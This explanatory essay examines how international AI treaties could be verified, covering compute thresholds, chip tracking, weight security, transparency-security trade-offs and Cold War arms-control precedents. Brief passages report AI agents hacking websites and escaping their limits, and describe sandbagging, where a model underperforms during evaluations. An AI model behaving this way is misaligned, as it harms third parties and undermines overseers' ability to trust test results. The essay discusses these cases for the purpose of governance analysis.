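# Conflicts between misuse, loss-of-control and stability aims in the verification of AI treaties

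## What are the three aims, and what would inspectors have to check for each?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a treaty or less formal bargain in which states accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory build and use AI systems. Proposals for such agreements pursue three aims, often in the same document. The misuse aim, also called nonproliferation, is to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people, groups or states that would use them for harm, such as building a biological weapon. The loss-of-control aim is to prevent AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can correct or stop. The stability aim is to reduce rival states' fear of surprise, racing and preventive attack.

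Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. The inspected state shows its compliance, and the inspecting party, which may be a rival state or an international body, checks it. In a treaty between equals, each state does both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares states that cannot check each other to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from restraint but neither can safely restrain itself alone. It gives the example of the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more deals possible and eventually allowed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

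A sample rule for each aim shows how much the checking would differ.

- For the misuse aim, each party guards the weights of its most capable models against theft and does not release them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model.
- For the loss-of-control aim, no developer starts a training run above a compute threshold without an approved safety case. The threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm.
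- For the stability aim, each party gives its rival advance notice of every large training run. Washington and Moscow adopted a similar device for ballistic missile launches in 1988.

### What leaves physical traces

AI development depends on specialised chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and shipments and payments go through customs offices and banks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists customs records and financial intelligence among the ways to detect a violation without the suspected state's consent. It also notes that a state could evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

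Developers install the chips in data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which infrared satellite images can show. A determined state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power plant.

During training, the chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights. Wasil and colleagues think an inspecting party could roughly estimate a site's FLOP count from its energy use, though perhaps only accurately enough to catch large violations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs as of 2024, would then take 25 billion chip-seconds, or 29 days on 10,000 chips drawing a steady 14 megawatts. An outside observer might well notice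 that power draw, but could not tell from it whether the chips were training one forbidden model, training several permitted ones or answering customers' questions.

If the run were split over ten sites, each would draw only 1.4 megawatts. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small data centres too. They chose this pessimistic assumption to make their proposals robust, and do not present it as a forecast.

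Training produces a file of weights. Copying the file leaves the original in place and produces no heat that would reveal the copying, and the copy fits on portable equipment. The evidence of a theft is mostly digital, such as access logs and unusual network traffic, and is held in the developer's own systems. Theft of algorithms, the methods that make training work, leaves even less evidence because they exist as code and as knowledge in engineers' heads. Better algorithms also gradually make any compute threshold less effective, because they let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP.

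Deployment means running the model for users. Large services again need data centres, with the same heat and power draw, but satellites can't detect a model small enough to run on a laptop or a drone. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

They conclude that verification should centre on chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. This helps with some of the three aims more than others. Counting chips can help inspectors check a limit on training runs, or a duty to announce them, because those runs need a great many chips. It helps much less with the duty to guard weights, because weights are a file and inspectors can learn very little from a chip count about who has copied it.

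### Four questions for each aim

| | Misuse aim | Loss-of-control aim | Stability aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample rule** | Guard weights against theft and release | No run above the limit without an approved safety case | Advance notice of large runs to the rival |
| **Who is the feared violator?** | Thieves, insiders, armed groups and hostile states; the inspected state mainly as a careless guardian | The developer, perhaps in good faith, and the AI system itself | The rival government |
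| **What must inspectors observe?** | Who can reach the weights, and whether a copy has left | The size of each run, and whether the safety case holds up | The size and timing of runs, and whether the list is complete |
| **Who may safely learn the result?** | Very few people, since a known weakness helps thieves | Everyone may learn the verdict; few may see the evidence | The rival must learn it, or the rule achieves nothing |
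| **How fast must a finding come?** | Within minutes or hours, before a copy leaves | Before the run starts, or at the latest before the system can do harm | Before the run starts; within hours in a crisis |

When the aim is to prevent misuse, the inspected state and the inspecting party may both want to protect models from theft, because neither gains when a criminal group steals one. This common interest weakens if the inspecting party is a rival that is likely to steal the model weights itself, since its inspectors would be a security risk inside the facility that stores them. This is one form of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets or vulnerabilities.

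The loss-of-control aim raises a difficulty that arms inspectors seldom meet, because a developer can report everything truthfully and still be wrong about its own system. Inspectors therefore have to judge the quality of the developer's argument as well as the honesty of its declarations. Test results may also be misleading. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation, among the open-ended challenges of testing.

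Stability depends on what the rival believes. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche then asked how Washington or Beijing, after a similar incident between them, could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Engineers may need weeks to find out why an agent escaped its limits, but a government that suspects an attack wants to know within hours whether anyone ordered it. The same incident therefore requires two inquiries, with different evidence and deadlines.

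Inspectors have to detect violations quickly enough to leave states time to respond. This response window runs from when a state learns of a violation to when the violation becomes decisive. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are "early and reliable", arriving before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. For stolen weights the window is close to zero, since nobody can recall a copy once thieves have spread it. For a forbidden training run it depends on the violator's hardware. The 29-day run described above would take about three days on 100,000 chips, so inspectors who needed a week to interpret power readings would be too late to stop it.

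### How verification works

Verification commonly begins with the inspected state declaring its data centres, chips or planned runs. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites and compare what they find with the declaration. The other parties also monitor the state from outside, using tools such as satellites and intelligence, which does not require its consent. These tools are called national technical means. The methods support each other. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan its visits.

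Wasil and colleagues survey ten verification methods. Five are national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer's offices, inspectors might interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. The last two would build checks into the chips, which would report their location or unauthorised use.

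Inspectors visiting a data centre can count machines, but Wasil and colleagues think the inspectors probably could not recognise an unauthorised run unless the chips kept activity logs. Harack and colleagues find that monitoring from outside can show the broad outlines of a rival's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could within about five years of serious effort if they had purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Both studies argue from engineering and from precedent in other fields, and Wasil and colleagues concede that it is still unknown how well some hardware-based methods would work in practice.

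### Why it is harder to prove that something does not exist

Each of the three sample rules contains a negative claim, namely that no copy has left, that no run has exceeded the limit without approval, or that no large run has gone unannounced. Harack and colleagues name the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as one of the basic challenges of AI verification. Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one hidden data centre, but even a thousand clean inspections can't rule out one somewhere else.

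Suppose an inspecting party initially puts the probability of a hidden site at *p*, and its search would find such a site with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the estimate falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When *p* is 10% and *d* is 80%, the remaining probability is about 2%. A trade ministry may accept that risk, but a general staff that expects the hidden project to decide a war may find it far too high.

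More methods help, up to a point. If three methods each catch half of all violations and fail independently, a violation escapes all three only one time in eight. Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to layers of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. But a clever violator looks for a weakness that the methods share. For example, a data centre inside a power plant may escape both the heat survey and the energy survey.

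An inventory can make the task finite. If inspectors know how many advanced chips the factories have shipped, they can check that no forbidden run took place by establishing where each chip is and what work it did. Old stock and smuggled chips leave gaps, but inspectors at least know what they are counting. No comparable inventory exists for copies of a file, so under the misuse aim inspectors can establish that the weights are well guarded today, but not that nobody copied them last year.

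### Where diplomacy stands

No current agreement between the leading AI powers calls for any of this checking. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and a new international body that would write standards, bring governments together once AI systems pass agreed levels of capability, and "enable verification". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) renders the last phrase as "verify compliance", which is stronger, because a body that enables verification might only supply methods and experts while states do the checking. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*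 (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the 22.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the next exchange by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary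 steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. Both arrangements serve the stability aim most directly.

The United States and China had not yet agreed on what counts as an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, draws on people close to the talks to describe the expected November agenda. It includes a common system for grading risks, along with rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and the consequences for not reporting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

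Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent then announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

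The dialogue session promised for November was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, refers to it as upcoming. Whether the delegations met that day remains unconfirmed.

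## Why does the openness that reassures a rival also expose secrets?

If Washington and Beijing moved from dialogue to verification, each would have to let the other see things it now hides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman (2019), studies this choice in earlier arms races. They ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though limits would save both sides a great deal of money. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted. States refuse because inspectors also pick up collateral information, meaning whatever an inspection reveals beyond whether the state is complying. As early as 1951, a CIA report recommended limiting inspections for this reason, despite identifying no other way to ensure Soviet compliance.

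### A model of the bargain

Coe and Vaynman's model has two players, a state that could arm and a state that watches it. In an AI treaty these would be the inspected state and the inspecting party, and "arming" might mean secretly training a forbidden model. In each round the inspecting party either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a peaceful deal on the issues in dispute. The inspected state then decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the deal. If it accepts, it also decides whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. The inspecting party may notice the attempt, and is more likely to do so if the inspected state is open.

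Without a deal, the inspected state stays closed and builds arms, and the inspecting party either tolerates this, arms in response or goes to war. Under a deal, the inspected state refrains from arming and gets better offers in return. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, a case closer to an AI treaty between equals.

A deal that depends on inspections has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating does not pay, and it must not give the inspecting party such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. In simplified form:

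*t*(min) ≤ *t*(max)

Here *t*(min) is the least transparency that detects cheating reliably enough to deter it, and *t*(max) is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. In the full model, both limits depend on the harm a conflict would do, the value of new arms and how much the states care about the future. When *t*(min) exceeds *t*(max), no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

The lower limit rises quickly if a secret project can succeed quickly. Leaving out the discount on future gains, monitoring deters cheating when

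[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*

where *q* is the chance that a secret project succeeds in one round, *t* is the chance that inspectors notice one that has not yet succeeded, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the project's cost. *S* is the most that the deal can pay the inspected state for its restraint, which a cheat forfeits on discovery. Take *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1. If *q* is 10%, inspectors must notice at least 33% of such projects. If *q* doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, they must notice about 88%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why rapid progress in AI would make states demand closer inspection.

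A strong temptation to cheat is not enough to prevent a deal, however. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, because each would save the cost of arming and neither would lose security. The obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use whatever else its inspectors see.

Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model fit AI poorly. First, the model assumes that everyone learns at once when a secret project succeeds, because a newly armed state wants to bargain from its new strength. A government with a much better AI model might prefer to use it quietly for espionage or further research. Second, it assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, but power readings and chip records are ambiguous enough to produce false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms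 make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state may be punished anyway.

### What the inspected states were hiding

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits. The office that concealed the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces where he lived were large enough to hide a weapons project. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of its AI laboratories to protect other secrets could be misread in the same way. Coe and Vaynman also argue, though nobody can test the claim, that the war of 2003 would not have happened without this trade-off between openness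 and security.

Britain feared that inspections would expose its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that France would learn Britain could not honour its guarantee against a German attack. So Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces, but it signed treaties limiting battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections.

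The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how the two limits can move. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The safe level of transparency rose partly because of this engineering and partly because Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with covering up incompetence than with protecting military strength.

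### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, attribute part of this variation to two features of the technology: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how far the technology is integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely integrated.

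| | Can inspectors tell military from civilian use? | How far is it integrated into other work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile silos** | Yes, they are large, fixed and built for one purpose | Very little |
| **Biotechnology** | Hardly, since the same equipment serves both | Deeply, across medicine, food and industry |
| **AI data centres** | The building is visible, but its use is not | Deeply, since one site may serve research, customers, spies and soldiers |

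Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places large AI data centres between the silo and the fermenter, because they are big industrial sites whose supply chains outsiders can trace. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They put AI in a "dead zone", where inspectors need deep access but granting it is too risky for states. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies should make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

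Their verdict applies most clearly to treaties that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. A compute threshold covers any large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether the model was meant for civilian or military use. That makes their task easier, but they would still have to tell a large run from other work on the same chips, which leaves the secrets in that work as exposed as before.

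States also left this problem unsolved in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to trade secrets, since inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry to separate offensive from defensive work. Daley adds disputes over research on biological defence and over export controls, so the trade-off was only one of several causes. Harack and colleagues also point out that the great powers could accept a ban they could not check because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security. States that expect AI to decide future wars are likely to worry more about cheating.

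### Which secrets an AI inspection would expose

According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off depends on the sensitivity of the information inspectors could see, the specificity of the evidence (how closely it is confined to the compliance question), and how much a rival already knows from its own monitoring. The rival's prior knowledge matters because an inspection cannot expose what satellites and spies have already found. Three kinds of evidence that an AI treaty might use differ widely on these points.

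If states disclosed where their chips were, inspectors could check that every declared chip was in the right place. But the disclosure would also reveal which sites serve the military or the intelligence services, which would help a rival target them with missiles or cyberattacks. The damage could be serious for military sites, but it would be small for commercial data centres, whose locations are usually known already. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is less worried, because nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This is a significant precedent, although Baker's optimism depends on methods of inspecting chips that protect private data.

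Utilisation records show how busy the chips are. Suppose a state reports hourly how many of a site's 100,000 chips are in use. The number stays near 60,000 for months, rises to 95,000 for 30 days and falls back. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the extra 35,000 chips have performed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival could infer that a large training run had just ended, estimate its size and prepare for a new model. Short drops during the 30 days would show how often the hardware failed. Yet the inspectors only needed to know whether the state had declared its run. Daley warns that over time such records could also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments and how quickly a country can mobilise its chips in a crisis.

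Training logs are the most dangerous to share. They may record the settings that developers chose, the data they used, how fast the model improved and which attempts failed. A competitor could use this information to copy the method and avoid the failures. The logs contain far more than is needed to check compliance, and a rival could learn almost none of it from outside monitoring. They would also be valuable to thieves, so a state that showed them to its rival for the sake of stability would put the aim of preventing misuse at risk.

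A treaty that needed only chip counts would therefore face a much milder trade-off than one that needed logs. Cryptography and special hardware might let a verifier get the answer it needs from the logs without seeing the rest, but that is a separate, technical question.

### Three inspections or seven

Even if engineers found a way to limit what inspectors see, governments would still have to agree on how much checking is enough. American and Soviet negotiators discovered this when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, the Western powers believed that a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev held that more than three visits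 a year would amount to spying, as the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts.

According to TIME's chronology of the bargaining, Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while Washington wanted 20. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal talks without an interpreter. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow said it might agree to two or three.

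Daley calls the two figures, three visits and seven, political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither followed from seismology. Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven visits a 10% chance. Either number could deter cheating only if inspectors had other evidence of where to look. An opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that both governments had in effect conceded that a few visits were enough.

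In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Espionage was a large part of the difficulty. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, finds that domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for world opinion also complicated the talks during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

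### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to a hypothetical warning agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and the agreement would forbid undeclared runs of that size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, record and take away. Both countries could continue developing AI, and each would get warning of what the other was about to train.

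He argues that improvements in monitoring could nevertheless leave less room for agreement, through a feedback loop:

1. The inspected state fears what a rival could infer from its records, so it provides fewer of them.
2. Fewer records leave more doubt about compliance.
3. Better analysis removes some of this doubt but also extracts more secrets from each record.
4. Domestic opponents of the treaty use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
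5. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

History strongly supports the claim that fear of espionage makes states withhold access, since Iraq, Britain and the Soviet Union all did so. The fear can subside, as it did in Moscow before the 1987 missile treaty.

Withholding records creates doubt only if the records bear on compliance. The American missile sensor gave inspectors less information than the "anytime anywhere" plan would have, but both governments still found the result sufficient. If a state refuses to share the contents of its training data, its rival may be just as certain about the size of a training run, but refusing to say where its chips are gives the rival reason to doubt that it is complying.

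The claim about better analysis is the new element, because AI is now one of the tools of analysis. Suppose inspectors need weekly utilisation figures to catch a hidden run, and the inspected state can safely release daily ones, so a deal is possible. Analysis then improves until monthly figures are enough to catch the run. But even monthly figures now reveal the laboratory's schedule, so the state will release only quarterly ones. A deal is no longer possible, even though the inspectors have become better at their job. Stored records make this worse, because a rival can reanalyse them years later with stronger systems, and the inspected state has to allow for that now.

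With other numbers, the same improvement could widen the room for agreement, and Daley does not measure which effect is larger. Coe and Vaynman point to Cold War agreements that became possible because satellites improved, and suspect that better sensing helps explain why arms control became more common in the late twentieth century. But satellites collected images from outside, with or without a treaty, so inspectors had to request less access. Better analysis of satellite images and power readings could likewise reduce the access inspectors need for AI. Better analysis of records that a state hands over under the treaty is riskier for that state, and Daley's warning applies most strongly there. In practice a rival would combine both sources, so the net effect is hard to predict.

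Opponents of the test ban did use technical doubt in the way Daley describes. An explosion inside a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley explains that this method of evasion was real but that its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Yet the official American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven in under three years, so domestic pressure did not steadily raise the standard. Coe and Vaynman also doubt that domestic politics is an independent cause. In their view, hawks can block a treaty over weak verification only because the other side already refuses stronger verification for security reasons.

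Reciprocity can stop Daley's loop at its last step, because a government that demands more access abroad normally has to grant the same access at home. In the 1980s this led Washington to abandon its own proposal. The restraint is weaker if one side has fewer secrets to lose or thinks it can hide them better. The loop is therefore best understood as a risk that grows when states share detailed records, are unequally exposed and face powerful opponents at home. Daley hopes to slow it with records that contain as little incidental information as possible and with joint tests of what monitoring can detect and what it can leak.

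### When the truth is not reassuring

If an accurate inspection report shows that one side is far ahead, the side that is behind may find this more alarming than uncertainty. The assumption so far, that news of compliance calms the rival, may then be wrong. Harack and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming weapon for surprise attack might have reason to renounce it, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike first while it still could. An enemy that read an inspection report confirming such a lead would learn that its time to strike was running out.

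The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains differing views on how serious this danger is. James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, because the rival could use decoys and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could itself provoke a preventive attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk lies in a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so she expects openness to help. Her argument is most convincing when the two sides are close, because secrecy then encourages each to imagine that it is behind. It is weaker when one side really is far behind, because openness would then confirm that side's fears.

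Revealing weakness is dangerous for the opposite reason. Utilisation records might show that a country's largest data centres fail often or that it has run short of chips. A rival that had been cautious might then press its advantage, by racing ahead or by timing a confrontation for the months when the other side could not respond. Britain's ministers had a similar worry that revealing their empty stores would encourage an enemy, but they also feared it would weaken a friend's confidence. Disclosing weakness lowers *t*(max) directly, because it raises what the inspecting party could gain by breaking the deal.

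Daley concedes that a country leading in AI has little reason to accept a warning agreement if it expects its advantage to last. If it believes it can win outright, advance notice only helps the other side catch up. His agreement makes sense if both countries expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a short lead to become a permanent monopoly, and the burden of a sudden emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

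In Coe and Vaynman's model, the weaker side could offer concessions on other disputes in return for the leader's restraint. With a lasting monopoly at stake, those concessions would have to be enormous, and the leader would have to trust that they would continue after it had given up its advantage. A warning agreement offers only an exchange of information, which is a poor deal for the side with more to hide. The weaker side may also refuse if it thinks the rules will keep it behind. In 1961 a Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, defended his country's return to nuclear testing on the ground that the Americans were ahead.

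States are therefore most likely to sign such an agreement while neither is sure who leads, and the agreement's reports may end that uncertainty. A secretariat could delay this by keeping the records to itself and confirming only that each run matched its declaration. But the rival must still receive the declarations, since it signed the agreement to get advance notice, and within a year or two they would show the number and size of the large runs each country had started.

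## Does keeping dangerous AI from more actors mean concentrating it in a few hands?

If a state learns from a rival's declarations that it has fallen behind, it will probably try to catch up by training more capable models. This raises the risk of misuse even if the state has no hostile intentions, because thieves could steal the models, its companies could publish the weights, and its customers could misuse them. Some proposals for preventing misuse would therefore keep the number of developers small, or permit only one for the riskiest systems.

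### How small risks add up

Suppose a company trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. At first it keeps a single copy of the weights in one data centre. To serve more customers, it copies the weights to other data centres, each with its own staff and network, and a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. The customers never receive the weights, but some may trick the model into helping with an attack. If a second company trains a comparable model, it creates the same risks. Attackers can then choose between the two companies, so everyone's protection depends on the less careful one.

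Assume that each site holding the weights has a 2% chance a year of losing them, that thefts at different sites are independent, and that one theft is enough to cause the harm. The chance of at least one theft from *n* sites over *t* years is

1 − 0.98^(*n* × *t*)

Over five years, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% with one site, 40% with five and 64% with ten. The 2% figure is invented, and assuming that sites fail independently may overstate the combined risk. If all the sites ran the same flawed software and always failed together, five would be no riskier than one.

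The risk from licensed users adds up in the same way. If 1,000 organisations use the model and each has a 0.1% chance a year of seriously abusing it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. However, the company can cut off an abusive customer, which it cannot do to someone who has stolen the file.

Concentration may also make attackers try harder. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers merging the West's leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A merger would probably make it harder for China to steal the weights, but it might also prompt China to try harder. In the example above, the five sites together have a 9.6% yearly chance of theft, so replacing them with one would help only if the extra attention from spies raised the risk at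 that site less than fivefold.

A merged project could spend more on guarding its site. But Forethought points out that the American government could also help several separate projects with security, and it reaches no clear conclusion about the overall effect on theft. The arithmetic supports the narrower conclusion that the number of copies matters more than the number of companies. Three developers with one site each would together face a 6% risk of theft a year, while a monopoly with ten sites would face 18%.

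### Guarding weights, chips and deployed models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes three defences against terrorists and other rogue actors: tracking AI chips and preventing smuggling, keeping the weights of dangerous models from them, and stopping them from using the dangerous abilities of models that companies already offer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists restrictions on open source. A treaty would need a way to check each of these measures.

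The inspected state could list every copy of the weights and the people with access to it. Harack and colleagues describe how the parties could also physically enclose a data centre so that no model leaves undetected, and encrypt the weights with keys from one or both sides so that a thief could not use them without the keys. If both sides held keys, each could stop the other from running its own model, and governments would probably accept that for very few systems.

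The treaty would also have to specify how strong companies' security must be. The American research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company met the third level in September 2024. That level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and only the highest two are meant to protect against hostile states. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still describes companies as unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A treaty that required protection against such attacks might therefore take effect with hardly any company in compliance.

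Chip export controls aim to stop new developers from appearing. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to follow agreed safety and security rules. Each of these chips would have an identity number in a registry, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would be held responsible for it. The registry would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield thinks exporters would keep their leverage because chips go out of date quickly, so a country that stockpiled them would soon need more.

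Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more cautious. Existing export controls alone do not show who uses a chip after its sale, whether a dealer has diverted it through a third country, or whether a banned customer is renting equivalent computing power online. Chips that meter their own use could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The few firms that now make advanced chips could add this metering, but by then they may have competitors who refuse to.

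For deployed models, a treaty could require companies to identify their customers and make their models refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors could then pose as ordinary users and try to get around the refusals. This would need no access to the weights, so it would be one of the treaty's least intrusive checks. But if a model passed, that would show only that it resisted the methods inspectors knew at the time.

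### What happens when a developer publishes the weights?

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. After release, inspectors may find the original file still encrypted and under guard, but these measures no longer protect anyone. Unlike theft, publication is easy to detect, but by then it is too late to respond.

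The delay that custody provides therefore depends on how far open models trail the guarded ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, roughly estimates, without measurement, that the open-source community is "perhaps several months behind the frontier". If the gap were six months, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a guarded model in January would be available to anyone by July, even if nobody stole the guarded model. For a longer delay, the treaty would also have to bind developers who publish their models. According to the Tribune, Washington and Beijing still disagree about open-source models.

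A ban on publishing model weights would leave users dependent on the companies that hold them. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, warns that power may become concentrated among those who control models, chips and data centres, and that this threatens the economic security and sovereignty of others, particularly the European Union. It describes open-weight models as valuable because they prevent such concentration, but adds that societies need strong defences against their misuse.

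A treaty could limit the damage to openness by restricting only models with specified dangerous abilities. It could also delay their release until, for example, software companies had fixed the vulnerabilities the models could exploit. A delay would help little against biological weapons if effective defences took many years to build.

### One project for the riskiest systems

The strongest form of concentration would put the most dangerous work in a single place. Harack and colleagues examine an agreement under which states would pool chips, money and staff in one cooperative project to develop "systemically risky" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect humanity as a whole, and ban such work everywhere else. This would be meant to avoid a costly race, and possibly a war, and to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

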